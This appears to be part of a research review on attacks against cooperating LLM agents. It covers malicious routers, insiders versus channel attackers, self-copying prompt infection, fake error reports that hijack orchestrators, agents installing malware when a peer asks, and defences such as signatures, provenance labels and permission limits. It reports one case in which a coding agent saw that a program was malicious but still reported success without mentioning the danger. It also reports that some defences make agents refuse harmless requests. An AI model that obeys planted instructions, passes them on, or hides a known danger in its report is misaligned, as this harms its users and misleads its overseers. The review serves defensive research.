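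Agents that run in a single process can still have an exposed link, because they usually call a model on another company's server. Many agents call models through a router, a service that forwards requests to several model providers. *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, a 2026 paper on routers, explains that the router ends the agent's encrypted connection and opens a second one to the provider. The router can therefore read every prompt and reply, and the agent can't tell whether a reply is the one the provider sent.

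When B calls its model, the prompt contains the messages B has received from A. A malicious router between B and its model could rewrite those messages without changing the other agents' traffic. It would then have almost the same power as the attacker in Agent-in-the-Middle, even though A and B run in the same process.

Some routers do tamper with traffic. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid routers and 400 free ones. Nine injected malicious code, 17 accessed decoy cloud credentials planted by the researchers, and one stole cryptocurrency from a wallet the researchers owned. The paid routers came from online marketplaces and small shops, and the free ones from public communities, so the roughly 2% rate of code injection is weak evidence about established commercial services. The study also looked at traffic between agents and models in general, not at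 messages between cooperating agents. It does show that some router operators already carry out attacks from the position the experiments assume.

### What message authentication would change

He and colleagues discuss monitoring and strict message formats as possible remedies, and Yan and colleagues recommend signatures, but neither group tested signed messages. The effect of signatures on altered messages follows from the definition above. If *f* is a signature check instead of a language model, and the attacker lacks the sender's key, then *f*(*m′*) = 1 whenever *m′* differs from *m*. No altered message meets the attacker's condition, so tampering cannot lower the group's score. The success rates in these studies therefore do not apply to links where ordinary code verifies each message before the model reads it.

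The definition leaves out withholding messages, though an attacker could do that too. In a chain, blocking A's message leaves B with nothing to work on, so the user still gets no answer. However, the group's software can report a missing message as a delivery failure, whereas a refusal that the attacker planted looks like the agents' own decision.

Lun and colleagues propose an alternative for groups that cannot manage keys. The sender sends each message over several routes, and the receiver accepts it only if more than half of them report the same hash. With five routes, the attack never succeeded when the attacker held one or two of them and always succeeded when it held three or more. As they acknowledge, this result follows from the majority rule. They also simulated all the routes in one process, so they did not test whether real routes can fail independently. If one company runs three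 of the five routes, an attacker who breaks into that company controls a majority.

In the same study, using a language model to judge the messages cut the attack's success to nearly zero in the AutoGen and Camel groups. But the judge blocked up to 44% of harmless outputs, and in MetaGPT it increased the number of tokens processed 35-fold. Lun and colleagues prefer signatures wherever the agents already have a way to manage keys, since a signature reveals tampering even on a single route.

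Signatures between agents do not protect against a dishonest router, though. B's software verifies A's message and then sends the text through the router to B's model, and the router can alter it on the way. The router can also change the model's reply before B's software signs it. The other agents then receive a false message with a valid signature from B, just as they would if B were an insider. To prevent this, the model provider would have to sign each reply together with a hash of the prompt it answered, and B's software would have to check both. Liu and colleagues report that no provider enforces cryptographic integrity between the client and the model.

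## Experiments that test both adversaries on the same system

The insider experiments and the message-rewriting experiments used different tasks, models and definitions of success, so we can't compare their numbers to tell which adversary does more harm. A few researchers have run both kinds of attack on one system. Their results conflict, mostly because the two attackers differed in more than their position.

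### Ten agents and fifteen meetings

Nakamura and colleagues built their Terrarium testbed partly for this comparison. In its main task, ten agents schedule 15 meetings, with up to four attendees each, in a day of ten one-hour slots. Only one attendee, the meeting's owner, can book it. An agent knows its own preferred slots and which of its meetings matter most, but it has to ask the others for theirs. Some meetings are in campus buildings, so the agents must also allow for walking time.

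In the planning phase, the agents read and post on several blackboards, each tied to a constraint that links their decisions. In the execution phase, the owners book their meetings. A schedule earns a point for each attendee who prefers the chosen slot, and further points for attendees who can get there. Nakamura and colleagues rescaled the total so that the worst possible schedule scores 0 and the best 100. The score therefore measures how much damage an attack does, whereas most studies record only whether it succeeded.

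The insider could misstate its own preferences and change messages only on its own board. The outsider could target any agent, action or board, and poisoned the communication one, two or three times. All agents ran OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini.

| Condition | Score (± spread) | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 81.8 ± 9.0 | – |
| One insider | 81.7 ± 9.6 | 0.1 |
| Outsider, one poisoning | 80.8 ± 7.8 | 1.0 |
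| Outsider, two poisonings | 80.6 ± 8.9 | 1.2 |
| Outsider, three poisonings | 79.1 ± 5.4 | 2.7 |

Nakamura and colleagues write that a single adversarial agent is enough to misalign the entire system, but they later call the drops in score not significant, and their table supports the later statement. Each condition had 30 runs. If the spreads are standard deviations, the largest drop, 2.7 points, has a standard error of about 1.9, so chance could easily produce it. Because the conditions shared the same 30 starting set-ups, a run-by-run comparison might have detected smaller effects, but the paper gives only averages. By comparison, replacing GPT-4.1-mini with the smaller GPT-4.1-nano lowered the group's score by 9 points with no attacker present.

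The project page, *Revisiting the Blackboard for Multi-Agent Safety, Privacy, and Security Studies*, still cites the 2025 paper and gives no newer scores, but the documentation for the current version of Terrarium describes the attacks in more detail. The insider attack changes an agent's own posts before they reach the board, while the channel attack adds a system message to every board. The channel attacker therefore has a wider reach, and its text may seem more authoritative because it doesn't come from another agent. The supplied insider example replaces every agent in the group with a hostile one, so running it unchanged does not test a single insider.

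A hostile member was far more successful at obtaining private information. Nakamura and colleagues had one agent ask another for private information that a third had shared earlier. The second agent revealed it with 100% accuracy, even though its instructions forbade this. In a sample exchange on the project page, the hostile Charlie asks Bob who else he is meeting and when, supposedly to find a convenient time. Bob replies with Alice's preferred times and the locations of several meetings. In another attack, the adversary sent the agents more text than the model's input could hold, and all 30 runs ended in an error. A ranking based on the meeting score would miss both the leaks and the failed runs.

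### Corrupting an agent or the messages it sends

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) came closer to giving the two attackers the same reach. It used two methods to make one agent's contributions faulty. AutoTransform rewrites the agent's profile so that it still does its job but introduces errors that are hard to spot. AutoInject leaves the agent unchanged and uses a language model to put errors into the messages it sends. Both methods were meant to simulate a faulty agent, but to the other agents, AutoInject looks just like a channel attacker who controls every link out of one honest agent.

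They tested six existing systems, two for each of three structures: linear (a chain), flat (a complete network) and hierarchical (a higher-level agent directs or judges the rest). The tasks were programming, arithmetic with hidden traps, translation and judging which of two texts is better, all scored from 0 to 100. The table shows how many points the scores fell under each method.

| Structure | GPT-3.5, profile | GPT-3.5, messages | GPT-4o, profile | GPT-4o, messages |
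|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 17.4 | 17.4 | 37.1 | 23.0 |
| Flat | 10.4 | 14.1 | 10.6 | 7.0 |
| Hierarchical | 6.4 | 4.9 | 7.0 | 3.8 |
| Average | 11.4 | 12.1 | 18.2 | 11.3 |

Corrupting the messages did slightly more harm on average with GPT-3.5, but corrupting the profile did much more with GPT-4o. Huang and colleagues explain that a GPT-3.5 agent tends to lose track of its hidden orders when the other agents ask it to fix its mistakes, while GPT-4o keeps following them. However, the GPT-3.5 gap is too small to need much explaining, since it reverses when they average the same experiments by task instead of by structure. Corrupting the profile then does slightly more harm, 9.4 points against 9.1.

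The set-up may account for part of the GPT-4o result. Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to carry out both methods, for fairness. Under AutoTransform, though, GPT-3.5 only writes the hostile profile, and the faulty agent then generates the errors with its own model. When the agents were switched to GPT-4o, the insider therefore generated errors with a more capable model, while the message attacker still used GPT-3.5.

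The ranking of the two attacks changed again with Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. Hierarchical systems lost more points when messages were corrupted than when the profile was (20.5 against 9.2), as did flat systems (40.2 against 37.8), but linear systems lost far more when the profile was corrupted (61.9 against 35.1).

The two methods also produced different numbers of errors. By default, AutoInject altered every message the agent sent and put errors in 20% of its lines. AutoTransform's error rate can't be controlled this way. When Huang and colleagues told GPT-3.5 agents to put syntax errors in 20% of their lines of code, the agents averaged 1.6%. When told 40%, they averaged 9.5%, and individual results ranged from 0% to 90%. Huang and colleagues say this makes fair comparisons impossible, and they studied the effect of error rates with AutoInject alone.

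On the programming task in those tests, the six GPT-3.5 systems averaged 64.7 without errors. The average fell to 60.6 when AutoInject altered a fifth of the faulty agent's messages and to 39.2 when it altered all of them. If an insider often fails to introduce errors and a channel attacker always introduces them, any difference between their effects is therefore partly due to the number of errors.

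However, adding errors with AutoInject sometimes raised a system's score, by as much as 12.1% for a debate system judging texts. In one programming example, the planted mistake was so obvious that another agent asked for a correction, and the rewrite also removed a genuine bug that nobody had noticed.

Huang and colleagues then tried two defences on a linear programming system that scored 76.2 without errors. The Challenger has each agent question what it receives, and the Inspector is an extra agent that reads and corrects every message. Together they raised the score from 43.3 to 75.0 against the corrupted profile, and from 40.9 to 73.8 against the corrupted messages. Both defences check the content of messages, so it makes sense that they help in both cases. But the Inspector can rewrite all the group's traffic, so whoever compromises it gains a channel attacker's powers over every agent.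 It also can't correct a message that is altered after inspection.

### One filter for both attacks

He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *To trust or not to trust*, tested a single defence, A-Trust, against Huang and colleagues' two methods and the Agent-in-the-Middle attack, which rewrites the messages that reach one agent. They looked for signs of a bad message in the attention heads of the model that reads it. Attention heads are components that determine how much a language model draws on each earlier piece of text. A-Trust runs a message through Llama-3.1-8B and records how much weight each head gives it, averaged over the message and the model's layers, which yields 32 numbers.

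Six small classifiers then use these numbers to estimate whether the message is false, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written. He, Dai and colleagues trained them on more than 20,000 messages, in which each bad message had exactly one of these faults. The system blocks any message that scores too high for any fault. If the score for falsehood is borderline, the system uses another model to check the message with a web search.

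Across four tasks and three topologies, A-Trust flagged an average of 82% of the bad messages when the attacker had corrupted an agent's profile, 87% when it had injected errors into an agent's messages, and 84% under Agent-in-the-Middle. Without an attack, it flagged about 8% of messages, counting only tasks that the group solved correctly. The rates for the three attacks are similar because the filter, like Huang and colleagues' defences, does not take into account who wrote the text.

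The attack success rates look much less alike. These are the figures for physics questions in a complete network of four agents.

| Attack | What counts as success | No defence | With A-Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Wrong answer | 39.6% | 42.6% |
| Corrupted profile | Wrong answer | 68.3% | 47.9% |
| Injected errors | Wrong answer | 74.5% | 49.1% |
| Agent-in-the-Middle | Refusal to answer | 94.6% | 23.5% |

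The rate for Agent-in-the-Middle counts refusals, while the other rates count wrong answers, including the roughly 40% that the group gets wrong with nobody attacking it. He, Dai and colleagues warn that the rates are not directly comparable for this reason, so they do not establish that Agent-in-the-Middle is the strongest attack or the easiest to stop, though it appears to be both. After subtracting the ordinary mistakes, the corrupted profile added 28.7 percentage points of error without A-Trust and 5.3 with it, while injected errors added 34.9 and 6.5. A-Trust therefore removed about four fifths of the added error in both cases.

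The corrupted profile and the injected errors are scored on the same measure, so their success rates can be compared. With no defence, the corrupted profile caused more wrong answers in seven of the 12 combinations of task and topology, including all four chains. The injected errors caused more in the other five, including three of the four trees. In complete networks of GPT-4o agents, injected errors did more harm on both sets of questions tested, the opposite of Huang and colleagues' average for the same model.

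A-Trust lowers accuracy even when nobody attacks. He, Dai and colleagues report a loss of under 2%, but their table shows between 0.8 and 4.1 more wrong answers per hundred.

They also recorded each agent's messages and expelled any agent that broke the rules in more than 80% of its recent ones. They report that this policy caught 100% of the malicious agents under every attack, including Agent-in-the-Middle, although that attack involves no malicious agents. In a related test on MetaGPT, He, Dai and colleagues count the attack's victim as a compromised agent. Expelling the victim cut refusals on the physics questions from 94.6% to 1.4%, but the group loses an honest member, and the attacker keeps its access to the channel and could target another agent.

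*GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) defines one attack on an agent's prompt and another on the messages between two agents. Its detector learns the usual pattern of a group's discussion and removes the agent whose response departs from it most. This is a sensible defense against an insider, but under a channel attack the removed agent may be the one the attacker deceived.

No attacker in He, Dai and colleagues' tests tried to evade the filter. The researchers argue that evasion would require access to the trust system, which they consider unrealistic. But the filter relies on a model anyone can download, and they have released their data and code, so an attacker could build a close copy and practise on it. An attacker would not need practice for some lies, such as D falsely posting that its person is free only at 16:00. That message is relevant, clear and well written, and no web search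 can check it.

### What the comparisons leave unequal

Every one of these comparisons changes something besides the attacker's position.

| Study | Insider | Channel attacker | What differs besides position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakamura and colleagues | Its own board and preferences | Any agent, action or board | Reach |
| Huang and colleagues | Makes errors irregularly | Alters every message one agent sends | Number of errors, and the model that writes them |
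| He, Dai and colleagues, profile against Agent-in-the-Middle | Sends subtle errors | Rewrites what one agent receives | Direction, goal and measure of success |

The attackers also differ in what they know. An agent with a corrupted profile reads everything the other agents send it and can respond to their objections. AutoInject's model receives a description of the task and the agent, plus the text it has to corrupt. Agent-in-the-Middle's attacker sees the messages sent to its victim but never the victim's replies. If one attack does more harm, the reason may be what the attacker could see rather than its position in the system.

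Even two attackers with one link each may not be evenly matched. *MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026) corrupted individual links in groups with eight different topologies, and found that the top 20% of links accounted for more than half of the successful attacks. An agent's role also matters. In one of Huang and colleagues' systems, corrupting the solver's profile left the group with 16% accuracy on the arithmetic problems. Accuracy was 14% when the solver and critic were both corrupted, and 2% when the solver and planner were. If an experimenter puts the insider in a minor role and the outsider on a busy link, the results will mostly reflect the difference between those positions rather than between the two kinds of attacker.

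### A test that holds the rest equal

A fair test could use one attacker program and connect it to the group in two ways. Suppose agents A, B, C and D exchange direct messages. In the insider condition, the program takes B's place. In the channel condition, B is honest, but the program intercepts and replaces every message B sends. Two further conditions serve as controls.

| Condition | Agent B | What A, C and D receive under B's name |
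|---|---|---|
| No attack | Honest | B's own messages |
| B absent | Switched off | Nothing |
| Insider | Replaced by the attacker | The attacker's messages |
| Channel attacker | Honest | The attacker's messages |

The attacking program should have the same model, goal and amount of training in both attack conditions. Training alone made a large difference to Ju and colleagues' insider, so comparing a trained attacker in one position with a prompted one in the other would not isolate the effect of position. In both positions, the program should also read the same incoming messages, know the same things about the group and send the same number of false messages of similar length. An attacker on B's links can read B's honest message before replacing it, so the insider should also get an honest draft to work from.

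With all this held equal, A, C and D can't distinguish the two attacks in the first round, and any difference in damage in that round is due to chance. The attacks can diverge only later, and only because of what B does. An honest B may notice that the replies don't fit what it wrote, and protest. On direct links the attacker can replace the protest too, but on a shared blackboard B may spot the altered entry and warn the others by another route. The test would therefore measure how much the group benefits from an honest B while it receives lies under B's name.

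The score should cover only A, C and D. If B also votes, the channel condition has an extra honest voter and will look less harmful for that reason alone. The experimenter should report the result for B's user separately, since that user is a victim of the channel attack but may be behind the insider attack.

Li and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the group answers correctly without it and wrongly with it. This rule excludes questions that the group always gets wrong. Those questions inflated the rates in He, Dai and colleagues' table. Language models may answer the same question differently each time, so a second run without an attack is needed to show how many answers change without one.

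The test would also need many runs. If scores varied as much as Terrarium's, with a standard deviation of about 9 points, an experimenter would need roughly 1,270 runs per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a three-point difference would take about 140 runs per condition. Reusing the same tasks in every condition could reduce these numbers, perhaps by a lot.

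After the equal comparison, the experimenter can restore the real differences one at a time. The channel attacker might be given control of a second agent's links, letting it make two honest members appear to agree on a lie. The insider might be given the long record of past sessions that a member would have. Each step would show how much harm one advantage adds, which can help a designer decide what to restrict.

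Finally, experimenters should repeat the whole test with signed messages. The insider's results should stay the same, and the channel attacker's should match the control in which B is absent. If the latter don't match, either the signature check has a flaw or the agents treat a rejected message differently from a missing one.

Even a fair test would measure only what Li and colleagues call a link's criticality, the harm done once bad content travels over it. They distinguish this from exposure, which is whether a particular attacker can get such content onto the link. A defender needs both measurements for their own system to decide which adversary to spend more of the budget on.

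## Experiments in which outside text turns an honest agent against its group

The attackers compared so far started either inside the group or on its channel. The author of a web page starts in neither place, but an honest agent becomes an insider as soon as it obeys text planted on the page.

In the meeting example, suppose agent C looks up a train timetable to see which slots its person can reach, and obeys an instruction planted in the page to offer only 16:00. C posts "16" instead of "10, 13, 16" under its own valid signature. The signature proves that C sent the entry, but the page's author chose what it said, without holding a key or ever accessing the board.

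If C changes only its own entry, the group has one false statement to deal with, as it did when D lied. But the planted text may also include an instruction to pass it on. C may then copy the text to the board, where B and D may also obey it and post false statements under their own signatures. A group of four can withstand one liar, but the page would have turned three of its agents into liars.

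### Instructions that copy themselves

Earlier researchers had sent self-copying text between the email assistants of different users. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) was the first paper to describe the attack for agents working together on a task. In its experiments, the first agent in a chain read an email, a PDF or a web page containing planted text. Later agents, such as a summariser and an editor, refined the first agent's answer without seeing the document. The planted text was an instruction for each agent to drop its task, do something for the attacker and repeat the text to the next agent.

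Lee and Tiwari ran 360 combinations of user request and attack for scams, malicious links and manipulated content. They counted an attack as successful if the last agent produced the harmful output without revealing the planted text. When all agents could read the full message history, the self-copying text succeeded 14% more often than an ordinary injection with GPT-4o and 209% more often with GPT-3.5.

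When agents saw only part of the history, the self-copying attack's success fell by about 20%, because the text stops spreading if one agent fails to repeat it. The ordinary injection rarely got past the second agent. Limiting what agents can read therefore slows this kind of attack but doesn't reliably stop it.

The attack succeeded more often overall with GPT-4o than with GPT-3.5, even though GPT-4o ignored the planted text more often. When GPT-4o did follow the text, it copied it more accurately and carried out the harmful task more competently.

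Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs. One agent started with hostile instructions, so the experiment measured how the instructions spread but not how they got in. They reached all 10 agents in the smallest town after an average of 4.7 turns, and all 50 in the largest after about 11. Each agent recalled only its three highest-ranked memories, so the instructions died out unless they also got the model that rated memories to rate them as highly important.

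Newer models still pass on such text. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports that 24% of infection chains reached the fourth hop with GPT-5.6 Luna, and 44% with Kimi-K2.6. Agents often kept the attacker's goal but reworded the spreading instruction, so a filter that searches for exact copies would miss many of these messages. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the infection rate was 0.98 for the goal alone and 0.71 for the goal together with the spreading instruction.

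### Honest reports that carry an order

An agent can also endanger its group by accurately reporting what it read. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) describe an attack of this kind, which they call control-flow hijacking, in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*. Control flow is the sequence in which a system calls its agents. In many systems, an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work and collects results, chooses the next step based on the other agents' reports about the previous step.

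The attacker in this study controls only a web page or file, which looks like a routine error report. The agent that opens it passes the error on to the orchestrator. The orchestrator assumes the agent ran into the error itself and tells another agent to fix it by running the attacker's program. Security researchers call an agent used this way a "confused deputy", because someone without the agent's legitimate authority gets the agent to use it for them.

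Triedman and colleagues tested three frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, with GPT-4o and three other models of that generation. A malicious web page got the system to run the program in 45% to 64% of trials, averaged across models. Older injection texts, which address a single agent, succeeded at most 1% of the time. The averages are approximate, since one is given as 58% but the four rates it summarises average 77%.

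A model's own refusals may do little to protect a group. Systems using GPT-4o never ran the harmful program when a user openly asked for it, but they ran it in 58% to 90% of trials, depending on the framework and orchestrator, when the request came through a web page.

In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and wrote warnings into the code. It then reported success without mentioning the danger, and the orchestrator told it to run the program.

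### Obeying a peer and obeying a user

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested whether models obey another agent more readily than a user. They gave 18 models, all available by July 2025, access to a computer's command line and tried to make them install malware. The request came from a user, from a document the agent retrieved, or from a second agent that had read such a document.

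| Source of the request | Models that installed the malware at least once |
|---|---|
| User | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| Retrieved document | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| Another agent | 18 of 18 (100%) |

Each model had up to 18 chances to fail, and one failure was enough to count it as vulnerable. Three models account for the whole difference between the rows. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B resisted the document, and Llama 4 resisted both the document and the user. The most effective wording for each source gives a larger gap, with a success rate of 78% through the document and 100% through another agent.

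Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy, but the agent that received the peer's request may have obeyed because its only job was to carry out the other agent's instructions. It might have obeyed a user in the same role. The peer's message was also a bare command, without the pressure and urgency that may have made the other versions look suspicious. To isolate the effect of trust in peers, the experiment would also have to give the same agent the same bare command from a user.

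Group members can also trust the wrong peer because of how the system describes it. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested orchestrators in 16 combinations of current models and agent software. Each orchestrator had four agents to consult, one of which had a risky goal. When another agent's evidence contradicted the risky agent, the orchestrator still acted on the risky agent's response in 72.0% of cases on average. The rate was 48.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 92.0% for Kimi-K3 when both ran in the same agent software.

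Acting on a risky response did not always end in harm, and Kimi-K3 had the lowest score for harmful outcomes of all 16 systems. When Mao and colleagues swapped only the labels showing which agents came from the orchestrator's own model family, the orchestrator obtained the risky agent's response nearly three times as often. An attacker who can edit those labels may therefore not need to write a convincing message.

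### Reaching an agent that never reads outside text

System designers often keep their most powerful agents away from outside content. Liang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this defense in *Don't Trust Your Upstream*. Their attacker has no access to the agents' messages, but it can use the system as an ordinary customer and plant text where an exposed agent will read it. It asks questions and studies the final answers to work out which agents exist and how work passes between them. It then writes text that looks like normal work to every agent on the path to one that can change files or run commands.

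The reconstructed maps were accurate, averaging 0.94 out of 1. Across three frameworks, five topologies and three models, the attack succeeded in 40% to 78% of runs. Without the map, success typically fell to about 20% when the goal was harmless but irrelevant to the task, and below 10% when it was harmful. An insider knows the topology from being a member, but this attacker learned it from outside, so keeping it secret adds little protection.

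Averaged over all frameworks, models and goals, the attack succeeded in 64% of runs in a star, 61% in a tree, 57% in a ring, 54% in a chain and 51% in a mesh, where agents have many links. The channel attacker studied by He and colleagues did best in a chain. The two results are compatible, because a channel attacker can write its message right next to the victim, while planted text has to pass through every agent on the way. Each agent in a chain may reword or reject the text, whereas the central agent in a star can deliver it directly.

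Liang and colleagues also attacked two popular open-source applications, one for research and one for financial trading, and succeeded in 17 of 20 scenarios (85%). They allowed up to ten rounds of improvement per scenario and needed four on average, so 85% is not the success rate for a single attempt. In two of the failures, the planted text ended up in a saved file that no agent read again. In the third, the input was mostly prices and other numbers, which left little room for instructions.

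### Labels that record where text came from

A provenance label might reveal the timetable's influence if C's signature doesn't. The simplest label is a few words identifying a message's source to the receiving model, but a model that knows a message came from C can still obey it. Lee and Tiwari put the sending agent's name in front of every message so that the next agent would not mistake it for a user's request. This alone cut the attack's success by only 5%.

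The label worked much better when combined with another defence. Pairing it with an instruction never to change the user's request cut the success rate to 3%, and pairing it with special characters that marked which text came from agents stopped every attack. But the special characters alone had also stopped every attack until Lee and Tiwari adapted the planted text, after which 76% of attacks succeeded. They wrote all their attacks by hand and acknowledge that automatically generated ones may get past these defences.

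Mao and colleagues' results also suggest that unverified labels are risky. Of the three defences they tested, hiding the agents' identities from the orchestrator helped most consistently. Some labels should stay, since an orchestrator may need them to identify the agent with calendar access, but ordinary code should check them before they reach the model.

Enforcing the label in code is a stronger approach because protection no longer depends on the model's judgement. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes two systems that do this for agents' actions. CaMeL separates the sequence of actions from the data the agent reads and restricts how outside data can influence what the agent does. Fides labels information for integrity and confidentiality and enforces those labels while the agent runs.

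In the meeting example, C's software could mark the timetable as untrusted, along with anything C's model writes after reading it. The board would then reject marked entries, so the planted instruction could not move the meeting. But C had a good reason to read the timetable. If the morning train no longer runs, C's person can't make 10:00, and the board would reject that accurate entry too. A narrower rule would have a separate program extract the arrival times and pass only those numbers to C's model. False times could still mislead C, but instructions on the page would not reach its model.

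Following information through a language model is harder than following it through ordinary software. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) points out that older tracking tools follow exact values through a program, whereas agents routinely paraphrase, summarise or translate an attacker's text. C's software could mark everything the model writes after reading the page, but the mark would soon cover most of C's work. Marking only text that resembles the page would miss the entry "16". The paper's tool, NeuroTaint, analyses an agent's records afterwards, so it could help a group find out what went wrong but would not stop the first false entry.

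Labels also have to stay attached to data as it passes from one agent to another. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that a guarantee based on information tracking holds only where the tracking is in place, which is rarely everywhere. If C belongs to one company and B to another, B's software has to preserve C's labels and interpret them correctly. A signature can protect a label in transit, but it doesn't correct a label that C's software got wrong.

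### Limits on what a deceived agent can do

When an agent obeys planted text, the harm depends on its permissions. Lupinacci and colleagues gave three models a tool meant only to test whether another computer responds. Requests from users and documents could still make the models misuse it, but when the request came from another agent, all three passed on only the address the tool needed and left out the rest. With a more flexible tool, whose normal options include running other commands, the attack through another agent again worked on all three. Readers therefore can't reliably judge from a tool's name how much authority it gives an agent.

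Even the tightest limits leave some room for harm. C must be allowed to post its own availability to do its job, so it can still post false availability when it is allowed to do nothing else.

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested permission limits alongside three other defences. They built a system of six agents that analysed financial documents, and ran 14 types of attack on it, using 50 texts for each. The attacker controls something an agent reads, but does not control any of the agents. They ran every attack on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and reported the highest of the three success rates for each attack.

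The first defence adds a signature and a record of earlier contributors to each message. The second checks all of an agent's inputs and outputs for instructions, unexpected formats and excessive length. The third restricts each agent to the tools its role requires, and the fourth monitors communication for unusual patterns.

| Defence | Through user input | Through tool outputs | Through messages between agents | Through the orchestrator's decisions |
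|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in system prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signatures and provenance | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Checks at each agent | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Limited tools | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Watching communication | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

No single defence helped much in every column, which supports using several. Limiting agents' tools stopped every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role, but many attacks caused harm without using one. Paul and Nandy report that all four defences together cut the overall success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. Weighting the last row by the number of attacks in each column gives 3.2%, and they don't explain the difference.

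The result for signatures is harder to accept. In these attacks, the harmful message comes from a deceived agent that has a valid key. Paul and Nandy write that injected instructions cannot forge signatures, but C in the meeting example doesn't need to forge one. The drop from 31% to 2.8% would make sense if the test inserted unsigned messages between agents, in which case it tested a channel attacker. It would also make sense if receivers rejected messages whose provenance record included an untrusted page, but the paper describes only a rule against unsigned messages.

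The checks at each agent look for instructions in messages between agents, so it is unclear why the success rate in that column stayed at exactly 31%.

Paul and Nandy presented the study at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They tested the finished defences against a fixed set of texts and acknowledge that an attacker who adapts may do better. The case for layers is sound, but the 4.2% figure is weak evidence of how much the layers protect.

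Liang and colleagues' defence, T-Guard, also combines several checks. It compares what exposed agents see with what they report, and restricts the actions of agents it no longer trusts. In a preliminary test on one framework with GPT-4o, T-Guard cut the attack success rate from about 48% to 5.2%, so it stopped roughly nine in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. They say it blocks 94.8% of attacks, but that figure includes attacks that would have failed anyway.

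### What resistance costs in cooperation

An agent that refuses every unusual request from its colleagues is safe from most of these attacks, but it is little help to those colleagues. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*. They simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents and sent one agent an instruction designed to cause an explosion. They ran 36 simulations with each of five OpenAI models under each of five conditions, and counted a run as robust if nothing exploded.

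In a separate test, they asked agents to do things that were unusual but harmless, and recorded how often they agreed.

| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Told to beware of suspicious messages | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Also told to act against their spread | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| False memory of refusing a harmful request | 83.3% | 87.5% |
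| False memory of refusing and warning others | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Safety instructions made the laboratory more robust but also made the agents refuse many harmless requests. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o accepted 91.7% of harmless requests without a defence but only 16.7% when told to resist actively. Berdoz and colleagues saw a similar effect, with honest agents agreeing less often when possible adversaries were merely mentioned.

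The false memories, which Peigné and colleagues call vaccines, seemed to avoid this drawback. Each was a made-up record of the agent safely handling a different malicious request, and was placed at the start of the agent's history. An example may teach a model what to refuse more precisely than a general warning does. However, the four defences differ only slightly in robustness, and the averages don't show some failures. With GPT-4o mini, half the runs ended in an explosion with the simpler vaccine, the same share as with no defence.

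Agreeing to odd requests is also only one part of cooperation, and Peigné and colleagues did not measure whether the vaccinated agents did the laboratory's real work as well as before. They note that they tested only simple attacks. Their result still gives designers good reason to measure how often agents refuse harmless requests whenever they test a defence.

### Whether the distinction still matters

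These experiments can be read as showing that the distinction between insiders and outsiders is obsolete. Any agent that reads outside text may start working for whoever wrote it, without warning, and the other agents see the same valid signature before and after. Lupinacci and colleagues accordingly advise developers to treat every language model as potentially untrusted. On this view, defenders should give all agents as little authority as possible and check every message, whoever the attacker is.

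This is good advice for stopping a harmful action in progress. It is less useful for keeping attackers out or responding after an attack, because the adversaries enter, act and leave traces in different ways.

| | Author of planted text | Insider from the start | Channel attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry point | Something an agent reads | Membership, a stolen key or a tampered model | A link, a server or the board's storage |
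| Reach | Whatever the reading agent may do, and any agent that obeys its messages | Its own permissions, and any agent it persuades | Every message on the links it controls |
| Response to objections | Mostly fixed in advance, unless the author can keep querying the system | Can argue back in every round | Can rewrite the next message too |
| Repair | Remove the text, clear it from memories and recheck later entries | Remove the agent, its owner's other agents or its model | Secure the link and resend the messages |

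Ju and colleagues' insider, trained in thousands of practice debates, could answer each objection as it came up. Whoever writes the timetable page usually has to guess what A, B and D will say. Liang and colleagues' attacker had less to guess because it questioned the system first. Limiting how much a system reveals to customers would hinder that attacker, but would do nothing against a member that already knows the group.

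Mistakes about the cause do the most harm during repair. If the timetable led C to post "16", expelling C removes an honest member, and its replacement may read the same timetable and post the same entry. If C's owner ordered the lie, clearing C's memory and readmitting it gives the owner another chance to deceive the group. C's signature is identical in both cases, so the group needs a record of what C read before it posted.

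## What has been seen in deployed systems

Attackers of deployed systems first have to reach the group of agents or its channel, and incidents from 2025 and 2026 show some of the ways they can do this. The best-documented incident is the exposure of Moltbook, a social network launched in January 2026 where AI agents post, comment and vote. For a time, anyone on the internet could rewrite its posts, steal its members' identities or add any number of members.

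### Moltbook's open database

Many of Moltbook's members are personal assistants built on OpenClaw, an agent program that can use its owner's files, passwords and online services. Roytburg (2026), in *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook*, points out that such agents may act on instructions they find in a post. *Form Without Function* (2026), a study of Moltbook's posts and instruction files, explains that agents also visit without being asked, because each one regularly fetches a checklist from the platform's server and carries it out. Agents fetched it every four hours at the time of the exposure, and on 5 February Moltbook shortened the interval to 30 minutes.

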